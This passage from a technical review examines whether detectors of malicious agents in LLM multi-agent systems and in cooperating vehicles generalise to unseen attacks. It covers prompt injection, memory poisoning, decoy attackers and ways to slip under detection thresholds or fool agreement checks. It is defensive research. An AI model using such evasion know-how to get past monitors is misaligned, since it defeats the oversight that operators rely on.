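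Chance is a much less likely explanation. BlindGuard learns from honest agents only, so changing the training attack should not affect it, and the differences between its results in the two tests show roughly how much the figures vary between runs. Its AUC moved by at most 6 points and its attack success rate by at most 5, whereas G-Safeguard's AUC fell by 32 to 35 points and its attack success rate rose by 8 to 11.

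Miao and colleagues, who reported the drop, had an interest in the result because their own detector, BlindGuard, did better in the transfer test. In their main experiments, however, G-Safeguard had a higher AUC than BlindGuard in all 24 combinations of attack and network, which would not have happened if they had implemented G-Safeguard badly. They could still have put less effort into tuning the version trained on prompt injection.

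The test's design was narrow too. The detector always flagged exactly three agents, the true number of attackers, so whenever it missed an attacker, an honest agent lost its links instead. This makes errors look worse than they might in a system that could flag fewer agents. The test also doesn't show how many unfamiliar attackers a fixed cut-off would miss. Miao and colleagues tried a cut-off with BlindGuard but report no equivalent for G-Safeguard.

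The test also covers only one direction of transfer, since none of these studies trained G-Safeguard on memory attacks and tested it on prompt injection. Nor did they hold out tool attacks, where the malicious text asks for an action instead of defending an answer. The result shows that a detector trained on one kind of attack can fail badly on another, even when both lead agents to argue for wrong answers to the same sort of question, but how often this happens is still unknown.

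### When the new attack is a close relative

In a milder test from the same paper, Miao and colleagues changed the prompt injection so that one attacker first wrote something unrelated to the question. This agent was a decoy, meant to draw detection away from its partners, which argued more subtly. With G-Safeguard in place, the attack success rate after three rounds was 19.7% to 21.4%, compared with 18.7% to 19.3% for the ordinary injection. The detector was therefore still fairly effective against the decoy attack, although that attack was weaker to begin with and succeeded less often than the ordinary one even without a defence.

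*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) tests related attacks more fully. Its system decides in each round which agents may write to which. A recurrent network, which keeps a summary of earlier rounds, takes as input each agent's last reply, the replies of the agents that wrote to it and the differences between them. It gives the agent a score from 0 to 1. The system excludes agents whose scores are more than a set margin below the average. It adds links between the remaining agents in order of the product of their two scores, skipping any link that would create a loop.

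Suppose agents A, B and C score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The link between A and B comes first because the product of their scores is 0.72. C's best link is with A, with a product of 0.18, but C will probably be left out because its score is below the average of 0.63.

The network learns by trial and error from whether the group's final answer is correct, without labels showing which agents are malicious. The score therefore measures how useful it is to have an agent in the conversation, and Fan and colleagues caution against reading it purely as reliability.

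In the TodyComm experiments, six agents running on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, discussed a question for four rounds. Two, three or four of them turned malicious in the third or fourth round. In the targeted attack, a malicious agent argued for one particular wrong answer. In the untargeted attack, it chose from a list of options that lacked the correct one. The table gives the group's accuracy first with TodyComm trained on the attack used in the test, then with TodyComm trained on the other attack. ARC-Challenge is a collection of school science questions.

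| Questions and test attack | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, targeted | 69.3% → 69.9% | 67.3% → 65.4% | 60.1% → 49.7% |
| MMLU, untargeted | 68.0% → 67.3% | 68.0% → 65.4% | 59.5% → 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge, targeted | 88.3% → 87.6% | 81.9% → 85.0% | 79.3% → 76.9% |
| ARC-Challenge, untargeted | 88.3% → 88.6% | 83.6% → 86.3% | 74.6% → 75.9% |

Eleven of the twelve changes are smaller than 4 points, and five are improvements. In the twelfth, the targeted attack on MMLU with four attackers, accuracy fell from 60.13% to 49.67%.

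Even that fall may be partly due to chance. The MMLU figures are multiples of 1/153, which suggests that the test had 153 questions and that the gap is 16 questions. Two independent samples of that size would differ by at least this much by chance about 6% of the time. This gap is also the largest of twelve, and the probability that at least one of twelve would be this large by chance is higher than 6%.

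The small changes are also less informative than they look, at least where there are few attackers. With two attackers on MMLU, AgentPrune reached 68.0% on the targeted attack, even though its links stay fixed after training and it cannot react when an agent turns malicious. TodyComm therefore had almost nothing to gain from recognising the attackers in that setting, so training it on the wrong attack could barely lower its score.

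The tests with more attackers are better evidence. With three attackers, AgentPrune fell to 39.9%, while TodyComm scored 65.4% after training on the other attack. With four, AgentPrune scored 24.2% and TodyComm 49.7%. In its worst result, TodyComm kept about 70% of its lead over AgentPrune. Its training therefore did transfer to an attack it had not seen, even if some of what it learned was specific to the attack it trained on.

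Transfer also differed by direction. Training on the untargeted attack lowered performance on the targeted one by 10.5 points, while the reverse lowered it by 3.9. If that difference is real, it is a reason not to guess the result of reversing Miao and colleagues' test.

Performance was worst when several conditions changed at once. Fan and colleagues trained one version on ARC-Challenge with untargeted attacks, a fixed moment of betrayal and 40% malicious agents. Its accuracy was 45.1% on MMLU with targeted attacks, unpredictable timing and 70% malicious agents. Another version, trained with targeted attacks, unpredictable timing and 40% malicious agents, scored 66.0% on MMLU with 70% malicious agents, even though the attack and timing also changed. The kind of attack was therefore not the only thing that mattered. Fan and colleagues suggest that random timing gives the system more varied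 experience to learn from.

These results are limited evidence against the drop in G-Safeguard's AUC because they measure whether the group answers correctly, which it can do with several attackers still in the conversation. Detection and accuracy are only loosely connected. In one of Fan and colleagues' comparisons, which used a different model (GPT-4.1-nano), replacing the learned scores with perfect knowledge of who was malicious lowered accuracy on MMLU with four attackers from 64.7% to 49.7%. They attribute this to disagreements between the two remaining honest agents, which the system settles at random. But one such agent alone is right 70.6% of the time, and choosing at random between two of them should be right equally often, so something else must have lowered the result.

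The attacks are also similar. In both, an agent is instructed to defend a wrong answer with a plausible analysis, and the only difference is whether the attacker picks the answer in advance. The resulting messages probably look much alike. The difference between the attacks is more like that between two versions of prompt injection than that between prompt injection and memory poisoning. Together, TodyComm and the decoy test are fair evidence that a system can cope with a new variant of a familiar attack, which is compatible with G-Safeguard's failure on a different kind of attack.

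### Looking inside the model

AcMAS, which Xu and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in July 2026, describes a detector that examines a language model's activations instead of the agent's written output. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally while it produces text. Xu and colleagues reason that an attack disturbs these numbers before it shows in the output, and that it may disturb them even when the output looks normal.

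For each reply, AcMAS takes the activations of the model's final layer at the last word fragment. It has a profile of normal behaviour, which is the average of such activations over a set of honest runs, after scaling each one to the same length. It then measures how far the new activations point away from the profile:

divergence = 1 − cosine similarity

The cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. AcMAS flags an agent when its divergence, which is 1 minus the similarity, is above 0.12. For example, an agent with a similarity of 0.80 has a divergence of 0.20 and is flagged. Agents built from different language models need separate profiles because each model represents information differently.

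This makes AcMAS an anomaly detector, and the profile itself contains no attack examples. It also needs few honest examples, since performance levelled off at around 50 recorded runs.

Xu and colleagues compared it with G-Safeguard on five sets of attacks, using agents built from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran each test both synchronously and asynchronously. In synchronous runs, agents take turns in fixed rounds, as in all the experiments above. In asynchronous runs, an agent acts whenever it has a task and the information it needs, so some agents act several times while others wait. The table gives the AUC.

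| Attack | G-Safeguard, rounds | AcMAS, rounds | G-Safeguard, no rounds | AcMAS, no rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 94.3% | 99.4% | 70.6% | 98.8% |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 92.5% | 99.4% | 66.7% | 98.5% |
| Tool attack | 90.6% | 98.7% | 61.4% | 97.6% |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 93.3% | 99.5% | 64.8% | 98.7% |
| Memory attack, HotPotQA | 91.5% | 98.9% | 63.5% | 98.6% |

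G-Safeguard lost between 24 and 29 points when the agents stopped working in rounds, although the attacks stayed the same. That is nearly as much as it lost on a new attack in Miao and colleagues' test. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the graph neural network, which learns from orderly rounds but then receives late and outdated messages. G-Safeguard's success with new network shapes and sizes evidently does not extend to every change in how a group is organised.

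They also report F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, and is high only when both are high. AcMAS averages 0.94 with rounds and 0.93 without, while G-Safeguard averages 0.71 with rounds and 0.43 without. The abstract gives 0.38 for G-Safeguard without rounds, which does not match the detailed results. G-Safeguard's F1 also varied much more between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with 0.03 or 0.04 for AcMAS, so it presumably did well in some runs and failed in others.

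None of the main experiments holds out an attack type. The profile comes from honest runs, so every attack was arguably new to AcMAS. This is a good argument when applied to the AUC, because the divergence ranks agents without using any examples of attacks. It ranked them almost perfectly on prompt injection, tool attacks and memory attacks.

The F1, however, depends on the cut-off of 0.12. Xu and colleagues chose that value on validation data to balance false alarms against missed attacks, which requires examples of attacks. They consider the method robust to the exact choice because F1 stayed above 0.92 for cut-offs between 0.10 and 0.14. Errors were more common outside that range. AcMAS flagged 12% of honest agents at 0.08 and missed 15% of malicious ones at 0.16. A new kind of attack that disturbed the activations slightly less than familiar ones could score higher than honest behaviour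 but still fall below the cut-off. Xu and colleagues could test this by setting the cut-off using prompt injection alone and then measuring recall on memory attacks.

The comparison with G-Safeguard has a related gap, because the main text does not specify which attacks G-Safeguard was trained on. If its training data matched the test, the results compare the two methods on known attacks. If it was trained on cruder prompt injections, part of its weaker performance would be another case of a detector failing on attacks it was not trained on.

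AcMAS also responds to a flagged agent differently. Instead of cutting its links, the system moves its activations towards the profile and has it write the reply again. The size of the correction grows with the divergence. At 0.20, it moves the activations about 35% of the way, and at 0.35 or above it replaces them with the honest average. HotPotQA shows why this might be worthwhile. Five specialised agents each perform one step in answering a question there, so removing any of them breaks the process. Groups with AcMAS produced a final answer in 96% of cases, compared with 68% for groups with G-Safeguard. (This measure counts any final answer, right or wrong.)

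When Xu and colleagues kept AcMAS's detector but cut off the agents it flagged, the completion rate was 68% and the attack success rate was 15%. G-Safeguard had the same rates on this task, although its detection was far worse. Better detection seems to bring little benefit on a task that needs every agent if the only response is to exclude the flagged ones.

Unlike text-based detectors, AcMAS requires the defender to have access to the internal activations of every agent it checks. That is feasible when one operator runs all the agents on open models, but not when an agent belongs to another company or runs on a commercial model that returns only text. AcMAS also relies on a profile of the agents' normal behaviour, which can differ between subject areas. Xu and colleagues found that its performance dropped when they moved it to a new subject area, where honest agents' activations looked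 unusual even without an attack. Performance recovered after they rebuilt the profile using 50 to 100 honest runs in the new area.

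## Do detectors for cooperating vehicles generalise better?

In *CP-Guard+*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe a detector of malicious agents among vehicles that share sensor data. They left one attack type at a time out of its training data, then tested it on the missing type. With strong attacks, CP-Guard+ caught every example of four missing types. With weaker attacks, its recall held up for some types and fell by half for another. This test was easier than the one in which G-Safeguard lost most of its advantage over chance, because CP-Guard+ trained on four attack types and G-Safeguard trained on only one.

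### What the vehicles share

In collaborative perception, nearby vehicles share sensor data so that each can detect objects it can't see itself. A car behind a lorry can learn about a pedestrian from a car coming the other way. Vehicles could send raw sensor readings, which take a lot of bandwidth, or lists of detected objects, which lose detail. As a compromise, vehicles in most research send intermediate features, which are the numbers a neural network computes partway between the raw data and the detected objects.

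In Hu and colleagues' simulations, the vehicles carry lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Each vehicle's network turns the scan into a feature map, a 32 × 32 grid seen from above with 256 numbers in each cell. The receiving vehicle aligns its peers' maps with its own position, averages them with its own map, and passes the result to a decoder, which draws boxes around the objects.

A malicious vehicle adds a small change to its map before sending it. All the vehicles run the same network, so the attacker can try changes on its own copy and keep those that most damage the receiver's boxes. Encryption doesn't help, because the attacker is a legitimate member of the group. The strength of an attack, written Δ, is the largest change it may make to any one number in the map.

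### How CP-Guard+ works

V2X-Sim, a simulated driving dataset, contains only honest vehicles, so Hu and colleagues had to create examples of attacks. They produced 42,200 labelled feature maps from 9,000 of its frames. For each attack example, they picked one of five attacks at random, so each type makes up about a fifth of the attack data.

Three of the attacks were also used in the ADMAC tests: Gaussian noise, the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). Here PGD takes fifteen steps from a random starting point. The basic iterative method (BIM) also takes fifteen steps but starts from the honest map. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W) searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

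To judge a peer, CP-Guard+ subtracts the peer's map from the receiver's own. If the peer has added a change δ, the result is

residual = (own map − peer's honest map) − δ

Where the two vehicles see the same thing, their maps largely cancel out, leaving a residual that contains the change. An image-recognition network (ResNet-50) then classifies the residual as honest or malicious. An honest peer also disagrees with the receiver when it sees a pedestrian the receiver can't, so the classifier has to separate this useful disagreement from the harmful kind.

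It learns by minimising the sum of two losses:

total loss = cross-entropy + 0.1 × contrastive loss

The contrastive loss is meant to cluster honest examples tightly and push malicious ones away, so that even a new attack would fall outside the honest cluster. The network encodes each residual as a vector of 2,048 numbers. The loss subtracts each class's average vector from every vector in that class, then compares the directions of the resulting vectors.

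As printed, the formula can't push the two classes apart. If every malicious summary moved 100 units further from the honest ones, the malicious average would move by 100 units too, and the loss would stay the same. Only the cross-entropy rewards the extra distance. Hu and colleagues' code may differ from the formula, and they report better detection with the contrastive loss than without it. But they report no such comparison on left-out attacks, where the contrastive loss was supposed to help.

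### Leaving one attack out

The table shows recall at the lowest strength, Δ = 0.10.

| Attack | All five attacks in training | This attack left out |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| C&W | 99.0% | 85.8% |
| FGSM | 56.8% | 28.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 55.6% | 59.0% |

The percentages are consistent with each attack being tested on about 290 malicious maps and 1,170 honest ones. If so, CP-Guard+ caught 167 of 294 FGSM maps when its training included FGSM, and 84 when it didn't.

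The good results for BIM and PGD are weak evidence of transfer. The two attacks differ only in their starting point, so when one was left out, the training data still contained a nearly identical attack. C&W is less like the others, and recall on it fell by 13 points. The FGSM result is more surprising, because with the published settings, the first step of BIM at this strength is exactly the FGSM change. Even with BIM and PGD in its training data, the detector did not recognise FGSM reliably.

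Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. When Hu and colleagues varied the weight of the contrastive loss at Δ = 0.25, average recall ranged from 90.4% to 97.4% with no clear trend, so two training runs can probably differ by several points. Variation of that size would explain the changes for PGD and Gaussian noise, but not the 28-point fall for FGSM.

Hu and colleagues attribute the low recall on FGSM and noise, even with both in training, to the weakness of these attacks at small Δ. But an attack that is hard to detect can still do harm. *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same team, reports a test of FGSM at a strength of 0.1 on another task, labelling each part of a map as road, building and so on. The attack cut the average overlap between predicted and true areas from 40.5% to 21.6%, below the 37.1% scored by a vehicle that ignored its peers. The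 perception network was different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the FGSM attackers CP-Guard+ missed could have made cooperating worse than not cooperating.

Stronger attacks were easier to catch. At Δ = 0.50 and Δ = 0.75, recall was 100% for PGD, BIM, C&W and FGSM when each was left out of training. At Δ = 0.25, average recall fell from 97.4% for known attacks to 92.9% for left-out ones. The *CP-Guard+* paper's figures for each left-out attack at this strength are unusable because they are identical to those for known attacks and can't produce the lower average. The drop in the average amounts to about 22 points in total across the five attacks, which could have been a few points each or one large failure.

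CP-Guard+ raised few false alarms. When trained on all the attacks, it flagged at most 0.09% of honest maps at Δ = 0.10, or about one in 1,170. The rate rose to 0.94% when BIM was left out of training. If a receiver checked four honest peers ten times a second and the errors were evenly spread, it would get a false alarm roughly every 30 seconds at the lower rate and every 3 seconds at the higher one.

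### Does better detection mean better driving data?

Hu and colleagues also measured how well the receiver detected objects, using average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall over all cut-offs. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. The table shows the average results across PGD, C&W and BIM. With no attackers, the score was 79.9.

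| Defence | One attacker, Δ = 0.25 | One attacker, Δ = 0.50 | Two attackers, Δ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| ROBOSAC | 62.2 | 63.3 | 59.7 |
| MADE | 65.3 | 65.0 | 63.2 |
| CP-Guard+ | 71.9 | 65.7 | 63.6 |

The two methods compared with CP-Guard+ both check whether vehicles agree. ROBOSAC tests random groups of peers against what the receiver sees alone. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) tests each peer separately for consistency with the receiver and uses a statistical procedure to limit false alarms. CP-Guard+ was faster than both because it doesn't have to produce and compare several sets of bounding boxes. Its median speed was 70 frames per second, compared with 57 for MADE and 21 for ROBOSAC.

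The drop in CP-Guard+'s score between the first two columns seems inconsistent with its detection figures. It reportedly caught 100% of these three attacks at both strengths, with almost no false alarms, and a detector that removes every attacker should score equally well however strong the attack is. But against C&W, its score fell from 69.4 to 60.6, below MADE's 64.7. It probably missed more attackers in this test than in the detection test. If so, the recall figures are too optimistic even for known attacks.

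### Checking agreement instead of learning attacks

CP-uniGuard needs no examples of attacks. The receiver first detects objects using only its own sensors, then adds the features from a group of peers and compares the two sets of boxes. For each of its own boxes, it finds the best match in the combined result and computes a mismatch:

mismatch = [loss of confidence + φ × (1 − overlap)] / (1 + φ)

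Here φ sets how much position counts relative to confidence. The agreement score is 1 minus the average mismatch. With φ = 1, a car whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.8 and whose boxes overlap by 0.9 has a mismatch of 0.1. If the car disappears from the combined result, the mismatch is 0.95.

The receiver splits its peers into two groups and tests each. It accepts a group that agrees with it and splits a group that doesn't, until it has isolated the attackers. With one attacker among eight peers, this takes about six tests instead of eight.

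Hu and colleagues emphasise that CP-uniGuard, unlike ROBOSAC, doesn't require the number of malicious peers as an input. Its designers still have to choose tolerable error rates and a starting threshold for the agreement score. The system then adjusts the threshold using recent scores, which it labels honest or malicious based on its own earlier decisions. The starting value mattered little between 0.001 and 0.5, but a value of 0.8 lowered average precision by about three points.

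The scores of honest and contaminated groups must also be clearly separate. Hu and colleagues try to prove that errors will stay within the chosen limits, but they confuse the top of the honest range with the bottom. Suppose honest scores are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 and contaminated ones from 0.1 to 0.7, and the designers tolerate 5% errors. The theorem's conditions hold, but its rule gives a threshold of 0.45, which rejects 42% of the honest groups.

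The most important requirement is that the receiver's own sensors work and that nobody has tampered with them. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) instead allows the attacker to compromise the receiver's features as well. If the receiver compares its peers with its own corrupted view, it could reject the honest ones.

CP-uniGuard performs well when the assumption holds. Average precision was 81.8 with only honest peers and 64.1 for a vehicle on its own. With CP-uniGuard, it was 80.4 under PGD attacks and 80.2 under C&W attacks. On DAIR-V2X, a dataset recorded on real roads, CP-uniGuard raised the score under PGD from 36.6 to 58.3, close to the 59.4 without an attack.

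In the same experiments, CP-Guard+ scored 71.7 against PGD and 73.9 against C&W, each time without training on the tested attack. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to CP-Guard+'s dependence on training, but they did not test this by running it with the attack included. In the earlier paper, where it had apparently trained on both attacks, it scored 72.9 and 69.4 at Δ = 0.25. The set-ups differ, but there is no sign in these figures that leaving out the attack caused the gap. The same two lead researchers describe CP-Guard+ as generalising strongly to unseen attacks in one paper and as failing to do so in the other.

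### Why transfer might be easier for vehicles

A vehicle can often see the place a peer is reporting on, so it can check the report, much as the robot that had already searched (1,1) could. CP-uniGuard was not trained on PGD or C&W attacks, so its similar scores under both support this explanation.

The evidence is weaker for CP-Guard+. Hu and colleagues compared three ways of giving the classifier the two maps. Subtracting one from the other gave an average recall of 97.4%, multiplying them gave 87.0%, and supplying them side by side gave 62.0%. The side-by-side version contains all the information in the subtraction, so the comparison shows that subtraction makes the task easier to learn. It doesn't measure the value of a second view. Measuring that would require a classifier that is given only the peer's map and tested on left-out attacks.

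Another possible explanation is that the attacks resemble one another. Four of the five exploit the same perception network, and the training and test data come from the same simulated world. CP-Guard+ may have learned the traces these attacks leave in the features. The results at Δ = 0.10 favour this explanation. If the classifier had only measured how much the peer contradicted the receiver, leaving FGSM out of training should have made little difference, but it halved recall. At higher strengths the results fit both explanations, because a large change produces both an obvious contradiction and an obvious trace.

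Training a network to withstand one attack doesn't always protect it against another, even when the agents are vehicles. In the CP-uniGuard experiments, a perception network trained to withstand PGD scored 75.6 under PGD but 43.2 under C&W, far below the 64.1 that a vehicle scored on its own. This is only indirect evidence about detectors, because the network had learned to tolerate attacks, not to detect them.

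### Attackers who plan for the defence

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test CP-Guard+ against attackers who optimise their changes to evade it. The *CP-uniGuard* paper has no such test either, but it describes how such an attack might succeed. Several attackers could invent the same object in the receiver's blind spot, or one attacker could keep its change just small enough to pass the threshold check.

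The agreement formula makes the first of these easy because it checks only whether the receiver's own boxes remain. As written, it doesn't penalise additional boxes. Simply penalising them would defeat the purpose of cooperating, which is to find objects the receiver missed.

Hiding a single object may also go undetected. Suppose the receiver sees twenty cars, and nineteen have the usual mismatch of 0.1. If the twentieth disappears, the agreement score falls only from 0.90 to 0.86, still well above the threshold, which settled at around 0.4 in Hu and colleagues' tests. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) therefore checks safety-critical objects individually, which makes small local changes easier to notice.

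Other agreement checks have shown this weakness in practice. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that three of them, including CP-uniGuard's predecessor, flagged every attacker using an older, untargeted attack but only about 6% to 23% of those using attacks aimed at particular objects or blind areas. They did not test CP-Guard+. An attack confined to a small part of the map would change the residual much less than one that can alter the whole map, so CP-Guard+'s recall on the five attacks in its dataset is a poor guide to how well it would detect localised attacks.

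## Why does training on few attacks produce a weak detector?

A detector trained on a few attacks can fail for four reasons. It may have learned to recognise the method behind those attacks instead of the harm in them. The new messages may be so unlike the training messages that good results in training don't guarantee good results in use. Attacks may be much rarer in use than in training, or the honest agents may have changed. These last two changes can make the detector fail even if the attackers do exactly what they did in training.

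The most informative experiments use detectors that classify a single prompt to a language model as malicious or benign, so applying their results to messages between agents requires some extrapolation.

### Learning the method instead of the harm

Suppose a detector describes each message with two numbers. The first measures a stylistic mark, such as unusual formatting, and the second measures how strongly the message conflicts with the receiver's evidence. Honest messages are at (0, 0). The training attacks all come from one tool that leaves a strong mark, and they are at (4, 1).

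Many straight lines separate these two points. A common choice is the line with the widest margin, which is the one farthest from the nearest example on either side. Here it passes through the midpoint (2, 0.5) at right angles to the line joining the points, which gives the boundary 4x + y = 8.5. The detector flags anything with 4x + y above 8.5, so the mark counts four times as much as the conflict.

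| Message | Position | 4x + y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 0) | 0 | accepted |
| Training attack | (4, 1) | 17 | flagged |
| New attack without the mark | (0, 3) | 3 | accepted |
| Honest message with unusual formatting | (3, 0) | 12 | flagged |

The new attack conflicts with the receiver's evidence three times as much as the old one, and the detector accepts it. The line y = 0.5, which depends only on conflict, would have caught the new attack. That line also separates the training data perfectly, but its margin is 0.5, compared with about 2.1 for the line the detector uses. Nothing in the training data shows that the line with the wider margin is the worse choice.

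Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces one form of it to cross-entropy, the loss that ADMAC, G-Safeguard and CP-Guard+ all use. When a straight boundary can separate the classes, training a linear model with this loss gradually moves it towards the boundary with the widest margin.

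Puli and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 simulated examples. Each contained one number that always gave the correct label, a shortcut that was ten times larger but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and 298 numbers of noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40%, worse than chance, on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most of the training examples and memorised the noise in the exceptions. Puli and colleagues prove that a model is very likely to prefer the shortcut when the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise numbers, and fewer than a tenth of the training examples contradict the shortcut.

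Their remedy is a loss that stops rewarding larger margins beyond a set size, which pushes all the examples towards the same margin. This discourages the model from relying on the shortcut, because doing so produces smaller margins on examples where the shortcut fails. The remedy helped on several image and text tasks.

This remedy would not help in the two-number example, because every training attack there carries the mark. A detector can give all the examples equal margins using the mark alone, the conflict alone or any mixture of the two. The remedy needs some attacks without the mark, or some honest messages with it. Shortcuts also have causes other than wide margins. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that networks still learn shortcuts when the loss controls margins.

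### Do real detectors take shortcuts?

Wang, Wei and colleagues (*False Sense of Security*, 2025) tested this on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. The probes were almost always right on new prompts from the collections used in training. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts without changing their meaning, the probes flagged at most 17%.

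This is good evidence that phrasing drove the results, although the cleaning may have exaggerated the effect. GPT-4o was instructed to use replacement words that sound or look like the originals, and one of the examples turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Nonsense like this could confuse even a classifier that doesn't rely on phrasing, and the rewording probably removed the nonsense too.

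When Wang and colleagues asked the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models did much better than the probes, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four collections. The models could identify harmful prompts, but the probes had learned to rely on something other than harmfulness.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) identifies a likely source of the shortcuts. He combined 18 collections of prompts, about 105,000 texts in total. Six of the collections are entirely malicious and five are entirely honest, so any feature that identifies one of these also reveals the label. A classifier could identify a text's collection with 89% accuracy from the model's activations, and with 97% accuracy from a more detailed set of features derived from them.

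Fomin's detector had an AUC of 99.6% on new texts from collections it was trained on, but 91.2% on collections left out of training one at a time. In three other language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 detectors, each trained without a different collection, because those scores may not be on the same scale. But accuracy, measured on one collection that was half malicious, also fell, from 94.5% when the training data included other texts from that collection to 69.1% when it didn't.

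Fomin then looked for the shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the most weight in one version of the detector, 14 lost at least half their weight when he left out one of the collections. Removing all 14 lowered the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, so he does not attribute the drop to these shortcuts. The problem is also hard to repair, since finding and deleting a shortcut may barely change the detector's behavior.

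### How far training results carry over

A theorem proved by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limits how badly a classifier can do on new data. It covers every classifier in a chosen family, such as all straight lines:

error on new data ≤ error on training-type data + ½ × distance + λ

The first term is the classifier's error rate on new data of the kind it was trained on. If it misclassifies 3% of such messages, the term is 0.03.

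The distance depends on how often two classifiers in the family disagree with each other on the old data and on the new data. Half the distance is the largest gap between these two rates across all pairs. If some pair disagrees on 5% of the old messages and 45% of the new ones, half the distance is at least 0.40.

λ is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new data that any single classifier in the family can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both, so training on the old data is unlikely to produce a good detector for the new data.

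The proof takes three steps. Call the best joint classifier h* and the trained detector h. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree on the new data at most half the distance more often than on the old. And on the old data, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these pieces together gives the bound. (When engineers estimate the distance from samples, a further term allows for sampling error and shrinks as the samples grow.)

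In the two-number example, suppose that half of the messages are honest in both training and use, and that the attackers switch from (4, 1) to (0, 3). The detector's training error is zero, and so is λ, because the line y = 0.5 classifies every message correctly, old and new. Half the distance is 0.5, because two lines can agree on all the training data and still disagree on the new attack, which makes up half of the new data. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 50% for both the widest-margin detector, which reaches that limit by missing every new attack, and the line y = 0.5, which makes no errors.

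The theorem can't predict how much accuracy a particular detector will lose, because the distance depends on the worst pair of classifiers in the family, even if nobody would ever train either of them. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) calls such bounds overly conservative for this reason, and notes that they are uninformative when the family can perfectly distinguish old data from new.

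Fomin's results show roughly how loose the bound can be. Suppose a linear classifier recognises 90% of the texts in a new collection and mistakes 5% of the old texts for new ones. Half the distance is then at least 0.85, and the bound allows an error of 85% or more. Fomin's collections are about that easy to tell apart, but his detector's error on left-out collections ranged from 0.4% on Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, to 57% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

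λ is a problem too, because calculating it requires correct labels for the new data. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) concludes that researchers have to assume it is small. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the same difficulty with a term in a related bound. Engineers can estimate the distance without labels, by training a classifier to separate old messages from new ones, but they need a sample of the new messages. For an attack that nobody has used yet, they have no sample.

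The bound suggests a remedy: make the old and new data look alike to the detector. In domain-adversarial training, a second network learns to predict which domain each example came from, while the main network learns features that make that prediction harder. But the main network may discard information it needs to recognise attacks, which would shrink the distance but raise λ.

Fomin tried this and six other standard methods. They changed overall accuracy on left-out collections by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, though he says he did not try every possible setting. His most revealing attempt removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the collection. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of emails containing prompt injections, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, which hides them in the output of tools. Some of the information that identified the collection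 evidently also helped to identify the attack.

A more modest remedy is to have the system flag when its classifications may be unreliable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a newer approach in which a learner receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and must either produce a classifier with low error or reject the new data. In a team of agents, a rejection could warn the operator to stop relying on the trust scores, but it wouldn't identify the attacker.

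### When attacks are rarer than in training

Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If half of 1,000 test messages are malicious, it produces 475 hits and 25 false alarms, a precision of 95%. If only 2% are malicious, it produces 19 hits and 49 false alarms, and precision falls to 28%. The detector still separates malicious from honest messages equally well, so its recall, false alarm rate and AUC are unchanged. To regain 95% precision without missing more attacks, it would have to wrongly flag only about one honest message in 1,000.

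Scores that engineers read as probabilities are also too high when malicious messages are rarer in use than in training. Suppose half of the training messages were malicious and the detector gives a message a 90% chance of being malicious, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 2% of messages in use are malicious, there are 49 honest messages for every malicious one, so the odds must be divided by 49. The corrected probability is about 16%.

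Fomin's data are 47% malicious, and his figures show how the change would affect a real detector. The table uses that detector's results on indirect prompt injections, which attackers hide in emails, documents or other material that a model reads. The precision figures are calculated from the other columns, assuming that all the malicious texts are indirect injections.

| Cut-off | Injections caught | Honest texts flagged | Precision, 47% malicious | Precision, 2% malicious |
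|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% | 90% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% | 93% | 23% |

Raising the cut-off helps only a little, and the detector then misses almost half of the injections.

Attackers are also common in multi-agent experiments. The rule in the BlindGuard tests was to flag three agents because there were three attackers. If there were only one attacker, the same rule would cut off at least two honest agents every time.

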